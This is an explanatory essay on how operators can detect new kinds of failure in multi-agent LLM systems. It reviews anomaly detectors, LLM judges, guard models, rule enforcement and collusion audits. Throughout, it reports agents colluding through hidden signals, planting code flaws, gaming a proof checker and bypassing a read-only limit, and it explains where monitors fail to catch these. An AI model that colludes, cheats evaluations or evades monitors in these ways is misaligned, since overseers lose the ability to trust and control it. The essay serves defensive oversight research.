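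Better features can reveal attacks that BlindGuard misses. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a few malicious words can be lost when an encoder summarises a long message in one vector. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore uses vectors for individual words as well as for whole messages. In their tests on the same kinds of attack, its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.996, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for BlindGuard. For the maths problems in a tree-shaped network, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.97. BlindGuard had missed abnormal behaviour by the compromised agents because its features did not capture it.

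But adding features can make detection worse. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the scores for words and for messages, AUROC on tool attacks fell from 0.91 with message scores alone to about 0.48. XG-Guard avoids this by adjusting the weight of the word scores according to how well they agree with the message scores.

LumiMAS had a similar problem. Its autoencoders trained without any failures, so every kind of failure in the tests was new to them. The threshold was less independent, because Solomon and colleagues chose it using validation runs, half of which were failures. These are the results for the combined detector:

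| Failure | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% |
| Average over seven tests | 77% | 27% |

(The second row averages three attacks, which count separately in the overall average.)

The instructions on the web page sent agents from one false link to the next, a pattern of activity that is easy to recognise. Biased runs may look much like unbiased ones because, as Solomon and colleagues suggest, the bias comes from the model's own training data. On poisoned memory, the combined detector did slightly worse than random alarms. The text-only autoencoder caught 71% of those failures with a 28% false-alarm rate, so the extra measurements made detection worse. An operator who doesn't know what the next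 failure will be can't know which version to use.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If a company has 100,000 normal runs and 10 failures a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 true ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven full-time staff.

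In general,

share of alarms that are real = recall × failures ÷ (recall × failures + false-alarm rate × normal runs).

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.01%, even if the detector catches every failure. LumiMAS's average rates would produce 26,700 false alarms a day and catch about eight failures. That comparison is a little unfair, because Solomon and colleagues chose thresholds for data in which half the runs were failures, and an operator would set them higher. They also use a language model to review the alarms, which cut the false-alarm rate by about 60%, but that would still leave more than 10,000 a day.

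The same calculation applies to supervised detectors. Anomaly detectors have an additional difficulty, because harmless interactions can be new too. People often cite the huge number of possible interactions as a reason not to rely on past failures, but it is also a reason not to rely on past normal runs. When a company adds a tool or an agent, most of the new behaviour will probably be harmless, but an anomaly detector may flag it because it is unfamiliar.

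Suppose the scores of familiar normal runs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After an update, 5% of normal runs involve harmless new behaviour, and their scores follow a similar curve with an average of 3. Quiet failures score 2.5 on average, and loud ones score 6.

| | Before the update, threshold 2.33 | After the update, threshold 2.33 | After the update, threshold 3.85 |
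|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100,000 normal runs | about 1,000 | about 4,700 | about 1,000 |
| Recall on quiet failures | 57% | 57% | 9% |
| Recall on loud failures | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

After the update, the operator raises the threshold to get back to a manageable number of alarms, and this, rather than the update itself, reduces recall on quiet failures. The detector still catches the loud failures, so the operator could easily believe that it is working as well as before.

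Retraining on the new runs would lower the scores of the harmless behaviour, and staff could then lower the threshold again. But if the update has also introduced a quiet failure, retraining on unchecked runs may teach the detector to accept that failure as normal. Staff may also miss the failure if they trace thousands of alarms to the new tool and dismiss them all at once.

Several facts make this approach more promising. Many new sequences of actions look familiar in the features a detector uses, just as many faults in ordinary software depend on only a few conditions. A large operator also collects normal runs quickly, so the detector may soon learn common new behaviour. Checking 1,010 alarms is also far less work than checking all 100,010 runs, and if a missed failure could cost millions, paying ten people to do it might be worthwhile. The case for the approach is weaker for quiet failures,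 which a detector may miss even at a threshold that produces a thousand false alarms a day.

Honest cooperation is particularly likely to cause false alarms, as Mohsin and Rahman found with AcMAS. A detector that treats any unusual agreement between agents as suspicious will often flag behaviour the operator wants.

### When most of the group fails

BlindGuard and XG-Guard define normal behaviour by comparing the agents within a single run. Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents in a discussion are benign. If a failure spreads to most of the group, the agents that still behave properly become the anomalies.

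For example, suppose a simplified version of BlindGuard scores each of eight agents based on its average similarity to the other seven. Any two agents have a similarity of 0.9 if they behave alike and 0.1 if they behave differently.

| Failing agents | Average similarity of a failing agent | Average similarity of a normal agent | Which agents stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | Failing |
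| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Neither |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | Normal |
| 8 | 0.90 | – | None |

When five of the eight agents fail, the detector flags the three normal ones, and cutting their links would remove the only agents likely to object. When all eight fail, they appear to agree more than the group did when only three were failing.

J-PACT weakens more gradually. If m of N agents share a concept equally and the others don't have it at all, a colluding pair's contrast is (N − m)/(N − 2) times what it would be if only that pair shared the concept. In a group of four, a third colluder halves the contrast, and a fourth reduces it to zero. With 700 colluders among 1,200 agents, about 42% of the contrast would remain.

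The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly those numbers. Molinari and Bettineschi give it as an example of a failure for which nobody had labelled data. They also cite a case at Google DeepMind, reported in September 2026, in which 100 agents coordinated around an exploit to cheat on their evaluation. J-PACT would not need labels in such cases, but Molinari and Bettineschi tested it only on groups of four with two colluders and leave larger coalitions to future work.

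Comparing a run with earlier runs, as LumiMAS does, avoids this problem, because a group in which every agent misbehaves can still look very different from normal runs. But the earlier runs must come from before the misbehaviour began. A detector trained on all of OpenAI's runs from June, for example, could have learned to treat the agents' notes in the package store as normal.

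## Can a general-purpose language model recognise a new failure?

An operator can give a trace to a large language model and ask whether anything went wrong. The model's training text probably includes audit manuals, reports on price-fixing cases and accounts of software disasters, so it may cover kinds of failure that are missing from the operator's records. This is probably the best reason to doubt that monitors will miss new kinds of failure.

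The model can also reason from what the system is for. Suppose the prompt explains that a second agent must approve every purchase so that someone checks it. A model could infer that two agents that instantly approve all of each other's purchases have defeated the purpose of the rule, even if it has no example of this. It might also work out that a newly added tool is harmless, whereas an anomaly detector may flag the tool just because it is unfamiliar.

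### What "unseen" means for a language model

Researchers usually call a language-model monitor a judge if it works from a prompt, and a guard model if it has been fine-tuned to recognise unsafe behaviour. A judge may choose from a list of failure modes or answer an open question. What counts as an unseen failure depends on these differences.

| Monitor | What it works from | When a kind of failure is unseen |
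|---|---|---|
| Judge with a list | The trace and a list of failure modes | It isn't on the list |
| Judge with an open question | The trace and perhaps a statement of the system's purpose | Neither the prompt nor the model's original training text describes it |
| Guard model | The trace, with weights fine-tuned on labelled examples | The fine-tuning data contain no example of it |

Outsiders can rarely check what was in a model's original training text, so they usually can't establish that a failure is unseen in the strict sense for an open-ended judge. Whether the model recognised the purchasing pact from an old fraud case or worked it out matters for predicting how it will handle other failures, because a model that relies on human precedents may do worse on failures peculiar to AI agents, such as messages left in folder names.

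### Choosing from a list

The automatic annotator for MAST, the list of 14 failure modes, shows how well a judge can do on listed kinds. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model, and with examples in the prompt it agreed with human experts on 94% of labels. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and two annotators would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

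kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The annotator's kappa was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 74%. Its recall was also 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. Without examples, kappa fell to 0.58 and recall to 0.62.

Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on two systems they hadn't used to build the list, but this measures agreement between human annotators. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, includes a small check of an automatic judge on other systems. The researchers' main label matched the judge's in 87.5% of the 40 failed runs they labelled by hand. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be between 74% and 95%. The judge labelled only failed runs, using MAST's modes, so the check doesn't measure false alarms or how well the judge recognises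 failures outside the list.

Finer labels are harder for a model to assign. Pitre and colleagues asked off-the-shelf models to label whole debates using their taxonomy and found the results unreliable. The models could sometimes identify a broad category, such as a failure to recover from an error, but they struggled when the label depended on which turn introduced a mistake or whether a later reply had corrected it.

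Judges can also disagree about the cause of a failure when they have the same information. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, an agent reported that its tools couldn't determine a politician's country. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. A wrong label may do little harm if the operator only needs an alarm. But the judges in that test could compare the agent's answer with the correct one, which a monitor in use normally couldn't do.

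### Problems with no place on the form

A judge may detect a problem but have no heading to report it under. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its judge scored conversations under only three headings: understanding what the customer wanted, using the brand's tone, and personalising the service. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring kinds of problem, half of which fitted none of these headings. In one test conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy first, but the judge had no heading for safety.

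The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of them raised an alarm, because the company had connected the alarm only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

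The notes described problems that the form didn't list, which is encouraging for the open question. The evidence that they would make good alarms is weaker. They covered 57% of conversations, so an alarm based on them would be useful only if most of those conversations really were faulty. The study also concerns one company's own product, which has a single agent. Still, adding a heading for "something else went wrong" and connecting it to the alarm seems an easy improvement.

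The question in the prompt can also be too narrow. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) finds that guard models and their tests mostly check whether an agent is performing a forbidden action. This leaves out duties that the agent fails to carry out. An agent that approves a colleague's code without opening the file may take no forbidden action, so a monitor would have to check whether the agent had reviewed the code.

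### An open question at the blackjack table

Rose and colleagues also gave two judges the transcripts of their blackjack games, 20 with hidden signalling and 20 honest. The plainest prompt was an instruction to make sure that nothing suspicious was happening. Other prompts described the card-counting threat or added example transcripts.

| What the prompt added | Qwen3-32B: colluding games caught | Qwen3-32B: honest games flagged | Claude Sonnet 5: colluding games caught | Claude Sonnet 5: honest games flagged |
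|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the threat | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| The description and blackjack examples with other codes | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Examples from committee discussions | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, neither model separated colluding games from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had a recall of 100%, but only because it flagged every game. Describing the threat helped, although the model still flagged 45% of honest games.

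The committee examples give the fairest measure of transfer, because Rose and colleagues trained their probes on the same kind of data. The model had seen collusion but not collusion by hidden signals, and it caught 11 of 20 games without a false alarm. That is much better than chance but well short of the best probes' near-perfect ranking, although AUROC and recall aren't directly comparable. With only 20 games, the model's true recall could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. Rose and colleagues don't say whether this version of the prompt also described card counting, which would make the test easier.

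Claude Sonnet 5's perfect score when given blackjack examples suggests that the transcripts contained enough evidence and that the model had lacked guidance on what to look for. But the examples may have pointed it to unusual bets, which are a simpler clue than the codes. The researchers told honest players to bet between $15 and $75. In the three signalling schemes they print, the colluding bettor bets $150 to $250 when the deck is favourable and nothing when it is unfavourable. If the judge could see the bets, it might have learned to look for these amounts. A test in which honest players sometimes made equally extreme bets would show whether it had.

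Results also depend on the model. Qwen3-32B caught almost no failures even with suitable examples, so a poor result from one model is weak evidence about what a stronger one can do.

### Catching the harm without recognising the scheme

A monitor can sometimes stop a new scheme without recognising it. In Rose and colleagues' code-review task, one agent submitted code with a deliberate security flaw, and a partner wrote a review that mentioned only cosmetic issues. Two honest agents, also language models, reviewed the code without knowing about the plot and almost always caught the flaw. In a similar task, where colluders planted a flaw in software being prepared for release, the honest agents caught it in roughly two-thirds of runs.

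The flaws were well-known types, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The honest reviewers' prompt also told them to look for security vulnerabilities. These cases therefore support a limited form of the objection, which is that a general-purpose model can catch a familiar harm when agents produce it in a new way.

The honest agents did worse when the harm was less obvious. In a task where four agents wrote entries for a knowledge base, a colluder's biased entry usually got through, because the honest agents concentrated on their own topics and skimmed the rest. A dedicated monitor might read more carefully, but it would still have to recognise a one-sided selection of sources as a failure.

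### Guard models on unfamiliar risks

Engineers fine-tune a guard model on examples that people or other models have labelled. *BraveGuard* (2026) uses complete traces, because whether an action is safe can depend on which files the agent opened earlier or where it sent data afterwards. The researchers label each trace as safe or unsafe and train several existing guard models to reproduce those labels. The models' earlier training may still help them recognise a kind of failure that is absent from the new examples.

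*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this directly by removing four randomly chosen risk topics from the fine-tuning data, then checking whether its guard still classified requests on those topics as unsafe. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. This is good evidence that a guard can transfer to a new topic. But the guard judged single requests, which may be plainly harmful from one sentence, whereas collusion between agents may be visible only across many messages.

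Moving from requests to traces seems to be harder. In *AgentDoG* (2026), general-purpose models clearly outperformed existing guard models on three collections of agent traces. The researchers suggest this is because general models follow instructions better and many guards had learned mainly from single prompts or short conversations. Their own guard for agent traces, also called AgentDoG, beat the other specialised guards and was competitive with larger general models. Fine-tuning can therefore work well when the training data resemble the traces the guard will monitor.

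Fine-tuning may also make a guard less flexible. *ATBench* (2026), one of those collections, asked guard models to identify the source of a risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm. Most of the guards had learned to respond to their own fixed prompts and didn't follow the new one well enough for the paper to report their results. An operator who wants to ask about something new may be better off with a general model.

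Further training on new incidents may not help much on other benchmarks. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), such training raised a guard's recall on unsafe runs by 1.06% on one outside benchmark and 2.76% on another. On the second, correct verdicts rose from 802 to 810 out of 1,000. The guard also became slightly worse at recognising safe runs.

A guard can instead receive its rules at the time of use. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on policies of 1 to 100 rules so that an operator could add a rule without retraining. Their four-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test set and 71.8% on another benchmark, DynaBench. This helps once someone has thought of the rule. A specific ban on mutual approvals would come too late to stop the first pact, but a general rule that every approver must inspect the invoice could cover pacts that nobody had imagined.

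None of these results comes from a guard tested on a held-out kind of failure between agents. Such tests are badly needed, because success with single agents may not carry over to systems of several. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) and found that the benchmarks test outside threats, such as malicious instructions, far more than risks that arise within the agents. The researchers also argue that tests of single agents can't predict hazards such as collusion and cascading errors.

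### Evidence missing from the text

Even a capable model can't detect a failure if its input contains no sign of it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the corresponding clean runs at the same rates because its input was identical, so it was not detecting the faults.

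When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. The faults were simple and the test involved one agent, so a perfect score would be much harder with groups of agents.

In Rose and colleagues' version of the peer-review experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 found coordination put into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so the count depends partly on how well a language model reads such traces. A judge would not necessarily have missed the other 227. If the rules require an agent to check a complete log before accepting work, accepting it without the log is a violation even when nobody discusses it. An operator might not be able to tell from the text whether the agents colluded or were careless, but could stop the approval either way. Silence is a bigger obstacle when no visible action breaks a rule, as in the many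 attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments where no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

### Traces too long to read at once

The message board in the attack on Hugging Face held more than 70,000 messages and files. If each contained 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the total would be 14 million. A model that accepts a million tokens at a time would have to read the board in 14 pieces. If a failure were recognisable only from two particular messages read together, the model would need both in the same piece. The chance of that would be 1 in 14, or about 7%, if each message were equally likely to be in any piece. Related messages are often close together, so the real chance would probably be higher.

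The model could summarise each piece and then compare the summaries, but the first summary would have to keep a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. That is especially hard when nobody knows what kind of failure to expect.

Some systems read large collections of traces to find patterns across runs. *Insights Generator* (2026) evaluates such systems by giving each one an open question about recurring errors, silent failures and differences between groups of traces. Under the instructions, every finding should cite at least three to five traces. This is a sensible guard against invented patterns, but it rules out a failure that has happened only once. An operator looking for new kinds of failure would need to allow reports based on a single trace.

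### Errors that the monitor shares

A monitor may miss the same errors as the agents it monitors. Suppose a group of agents agrees on a wrong answer because the model they all run on has learned something false. A judge running on the same model may rate their discussion as sound. This matters because agents often agree without checking the answer, as Pitre and colleagues found.

Changing the prompt may not remove such errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran five judging methods on the same underlying model and looked for runs that at least four got wrong. The researchers treat these runs as difficult for the model itself rather than for a particular method.

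Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures independently, only 4% of failures get past both. A judge from another developer may be less likely to share the agents' errors, but models trained on similar text can still make the same errors. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same staged failures and counting the ones that neither catches.

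## What can catch a failure that no detector was trained on?

The logistic detector described earlier gave the purchasing pact a score of 0.008, but a company can stop the pact without recognising it. Suppose the company's payment system releases money only after approval from an agent that never makes purchases. The first payment that one buyer approves for another then fails, whether or not the two agents ever discussed a pact.

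Srikumar and Nguyen are partly right to argue that controls like the payment rule depend on predicting the failure. Whoever wrote that rule had to predict the harm, a purchase that nobody independent had checked, but not how the agents would cause it. Other methods that work without past examples also need some advance knowledge, though the kind varies by method.

### Rules and limits

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one of the paper's examples, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation.

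In one study, researchers wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code, then gave a coding agent 750 dangerous instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Of the 89 programs that the rules let through, 58 were in two categories where the agent hadn't produced the flaw it was asked for. Most of the others were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

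In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also slightly reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

These tests used the kinds of risk the researchers had written the rules for, so they don't measure how well rules catch new kinds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novel risks need additional rules. But some rules cover much more than others, depending on how they are written. One household rule stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that can safely get wet. It prevented 96 of the dangerous scenarios, and it would also protect a device nobody had thought of. When a language model wrote rules for the coding agent, some covered only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar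 ones. A list of what is allowed handles unexpected cases better than a list of what is forbidden, although it also blocks harmless actions nobody thought to list.

Rules for a group of agents have to cover what several agents did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that does this by linking each event to the earlier messages, tool results and approvals that may have influenced it. Just before an agent acts, FORGE checks the rules against this history. One rule blocks a protected action if the history contains no approval.

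A company might similarly require a second agent to approve every payment. The pact satisfies this rule because agents A and B approve all of each other's purchases. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such cases from FORGE's guarantee, which doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis that identifies the same weakness. Separation of duties means that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action, but it turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another.

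The company could bar agents from approving purchases by anyone who has approved theirs. That would stop a pact of two but not a ring of three, in which A approves B's purchases, B approves C's and C approves A's. It would also disrupt the ten honest agents in the earlier example, who spread their approvals over all the others. Barring buyers from approving any purchases would stop rings of buyers of any size. An approver could still join the pact or approve purchases without looking at them.

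Spending limits work even when nobody has foreseen the scheme, but they only cap the loss. If each agent can spend $5,000 a day, a pact between two agents can waste at most $10,000 a day, or $300,000 if the company notices after 30 days. With 700 agents, the daily maximum is $3.5 million, so the company also needs a limit for the whole group.

A control can check only the actions that pass through it (*guardscope*, 2026), so a rule doesn't work if agents can get around the place where the company enforces it. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They used their read access to leave about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mainly to help each other with their task.

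A rule may also lack a fact it needs. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes actions that look safe to each agent but together break a company's policy, because different departments hold the relevant facts. For example, a purchasing agent might pay a supplier that the legal department has just suspended. The paper proposes passing security information between departments without exposing the underlying data.

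### Checking the result

Some rules check an agent's result instead of its actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a program that recalculates the total an agent reports, using the tool results the agent received. The program needs no examples of failure and no alarm threshold. It caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. On the same runs, an anomaly detector caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

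The check raised no false alarms in 63 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The test also used single agents and tasks whose answers a program could recalculate. No simple calculation can show whether a policy recommendation is sound, but for invoices, bookings and stock counts, a check like this seems easy enough to try before training any detector.

Evidence is mixed on whether rule checks improve an agent's work overall. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks before an action improved safety and task success, because they stopped agents from silently corrupting a database. The rule checks tested in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had no significant effect.

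### Measuring what collusion costs

An auditor can look for the damage from collusion without knowing how the agents coordinated. *Colosseum* measures this damage as regret, the gap between the best joint outcome and the one the agents reached. It also calculates each agent's regret, the amount that agent could have gained by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. A large positive advantage means the suspected colluders have done much better for themselves than the others have. If suspected colluders A and B each have a regret of 1, while C has 5 and D has 7, the coalition advantage is 6 − 1 = 5.

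The researchers tested 19 language models on cooperative tasks. In one condition, they gave two agents a private channel but didn't tell them to collude. For 11 of the 19 models, the coalition advantage was higher than in groups with only a public channel. This count is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about 32% of the time. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

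A language model scored the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. When the agents had no instruction to collude, the score rose by at least one point for only 2 of the 19 models. Regret might therefore reveal quiet collusion that a judge misses, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the rise in regret in 11 models could be chance.

The total result can look normal while colluders take a larger share. In a simulated hospital system, when coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources tried to benefit themselves, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without collusion. It rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when such coalitions tried to damage the whole system at their own expense. An auditor who checked only the total would probably notice the sabotage but miss the favouritism.

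The coalition advantage was usually positive in the cases of favouritism, but calculating it requires knowing who the colluders are. An auditor could try every pair, but the two agents with the lowest regret will always seem to have an advantage unless all agents have the same regret. With 50 agents, the auditor would have to decide whether the largest advantage among 1,225 pairs is greater than chance would produce.

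The auditor also needs a benchmark. If a purchasing agent pays $1,300 for a laptop that other suppliers sell for $1,000, the auditor can see the $300 difference regardless of how the purchase was approved. A bespoke consulting contract may have no comparable price. When nobody can calculate the best outcome, *Colosseum* uses the result of normal operation as the benchmark, but if agents were already colluding then, the benchmark includes the effects of their collusion. Its tests also used short tasks with explicit objectives, and the method would be harder to apply to work whose results take months to appear.

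### When agents report each other

Other agents can often notice misconduct because they work with the same files and messages. A Google DeepMind study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), gives the clearest example so far. As Kumari reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked them to prove 71 mathematical statements, and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public board, private messages, and a shared library to which the system added every accepted proof.

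After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one of them found a way to pass the automatic check without proving the intended statement. Other agents learned the method from the library and private messages. About 27 minutes later, the group had used it to pass the check on the remaining 34 problems.

According to Kumari, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw readily, 5% did so after first following the rules, about 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. Most of those that knew about the cheating therefore objected, although nobody had trained them to detect this exploit or asked them to watch for cheating. Some examined the suspicious proofs, warned others and filed complaints. They also suggested checking whether each submission proved the statement it was meant to prove.

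The complaints didn't stop the cheating. Agents couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody read the complaints during the run. Clark quotes a public warning saying that all the problems had already gone. Even an attentive reader of the complaints would have had at most 27 minutes to act. The complaints could still have helped the organisers correct the results afterwards.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred across independent runs. But these accounts don't include how often agents make accusations when nobody is cheating. An operator would need that false-alarm rate before relying on the agents' reports.

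The cheating was also relatively easy to recognise, because it broke an explicit instruction and the evidence was in a library that every agent could read. Two agents that approve each other's purchases in private would leave their colleagues much less to report. And if all the agents consider an action acceptable, none will object to it. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. DeepMind's agents all ran on one model and still split into cheats and objectors, so the correlation is far from complete. Would-be objectors can also change sides, as the 5% did when they watched rivals take the credit.

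### Searching before deployment

Operators can also look for new kinds of failure before agents do real work. They can run the agents in simulation, have people try to provoke failures, and use covering arrays to test many combinations of settings. They can then use each failure they find as an example for a detector or write a rule for it. DeepMind's researchers found the cheating this way by accident while studying how agents collaborate.

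*Colosseum* is a more deliberate example. It gave agents a private channel they could use to collude and tested what they did with it. An operator could do the same with the purchasing agents by letting buyers approve each other's requests in a simulation. The operator would have to think of the opportunity, but that is easier than listing every scheme agents might use it for.

Rare failures take many runs to find. By the rule of three, finding one that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to use, gradually increasing exposure to harm. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, and a company needs two days to notice it and shut the system down. At 100,000 runs a day, about 20 failures happen in that time. At 1,000 runs a day, the first failure appears after about ten days on average, and the company will probably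 stop the system before a second one.

Small trials are less informative about failures that depend on group size. A trial with 12 agents has 66 pairs that could interact, compared with about 720,000 among the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board. Testing can also do damage if the agents escape the test, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Learning from the first miss

After deployment, an anomaly detector can help people find new kinds of failure even if most of its alarms are false. In the earlier example, staff faced about 1,000 alarms a day. If software sorts these into 40 groups of similar traces and staff read three from each group, they read 120 traces, which takes about ten hours at five minutes each. They will find a new failure if it forms its own group. If a single failed run is grouped with 99 harmless ones, they have a 3% chance of reading it. They won't find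 a failure this way if it never raised an alarm, because it won't be in any group.

Once someone recognises a new kind of failure, a few examples may be enough to catch most later cases. Wang and colleagues gave a language model 75 of the 750 risky coding scenarios, an average of three for each kind of risk, and asked it to write rules. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. The model also received a description of each risk, so the examples alone don't account for this result. A similar test with household tasks is harder to interpret because the paper labels its main figure, 95.56%, inconsistently.

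Learned detectors may need more examples, but they can improve a great deal with them. G-Safeguard, for instance, did far better on memory attacks when its training data included them.

The detector may also need new data from normal runs when the company changes models. Dubey calibrated an anomaly detector on agents running on one language model, then tested it on agents running on another. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new agents raised its AUROC to 0.885.

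A detector that needs an example of each kind of failure will miss the first one, even with perfect retraining. Suppose a log of 200 failures contains 40 kinds, all initially unknown to the detector, and one example is enough for it to recognise a kind. If engineers retrain it immediately after every miss, it catches 160 failures and misses 40, one of each kind. Retraining doesn't help with kinds that occur only once.

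The loss can be much larger than those counts suggest. If 199 of the failures cost $1,000 each and one first occurrence costs $1 million, immediate retraining reduces the total loss by only 13%. A first occurrence may also involve many agents before anyone can retrain a detector. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face a "canonical event" for frontier AI and says OpenAI has slowed its development of new models while it strengthens its safeguards.

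Catching a failure before its effects become permanent can greatly reduce the harm from its first occurrence. Dubey restarted flagged runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Restarting works for a task that can be repeated, such as a calculation, but it can't undo the publication of a secret.

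### What each method has to know

| Method | What someone must know or have beforehand | New failures it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and limits | Which actions or results are unacceptable, and where to block them | Harm that the rules permit, or actions that bypass the checkpoint |
| Regret audit | The objective and a benchmark, plus the suspected colluders for the coalition advantage | Harm that the objective doesn't measure |
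| Reports by other agents | A norm that agents can apply, and someone to act on their reports | Behaviour that other agents can't see or don't object to |
| Search before deployment | Which conditions to try, and how to recognise a bad result | Failures that need conditions absent from the tests |
| Review of grouped anomalies | What normal runs look like in the chosen features | Failures that raise no alarm, or get lost in a large harmless group |
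| Retraining | At least one recognised example | The first occurrence |

Operators can use both a rule about approvers and an audit of prices. The two require different knowledge, so either may catch a pact that the other misses.

### When several layers help

Dubey found that a language-model judge and an anomaly detector had different weaknesses. The judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. The anomaly detector caught all of the corrupted cases. The failures were staged and came from single agents, but an operator combining methods should look for ones whose weaknesses differ in this way.

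Adding layers helps much less if the same failures are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose half of all failures are easy to catch and half are hard, and each layer misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 20% overall. If two layers' misses were independent across all failures, 4% of failures would get past both. If their misses are independent only within each group, about 7% get past both.

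| Layers | Loud failures that get through | Quiet failures that get through | All failures that get through | Expected from the 20% figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 4% |
| 3 | less than 0.01% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

Three layers together miss more than three times as many failures as multiplying their miss rates would predict, and nearly all of the missed failures are quiet. New kinds of failure may be hard for every layer in the same way, especially if engineers tuned all the layers on the same past cases.

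Layers miss more of the same failures when they share an input. An anomaly detector, a judge and a supervised detector that all read the same trace will all miss a deal made through an unlogged channel. A payment rule can still stop the deal, because the money has to pass through the payment system. An operator will usually gain more from a layer that uses a separate source of evidence than from another program that reads the same trace.

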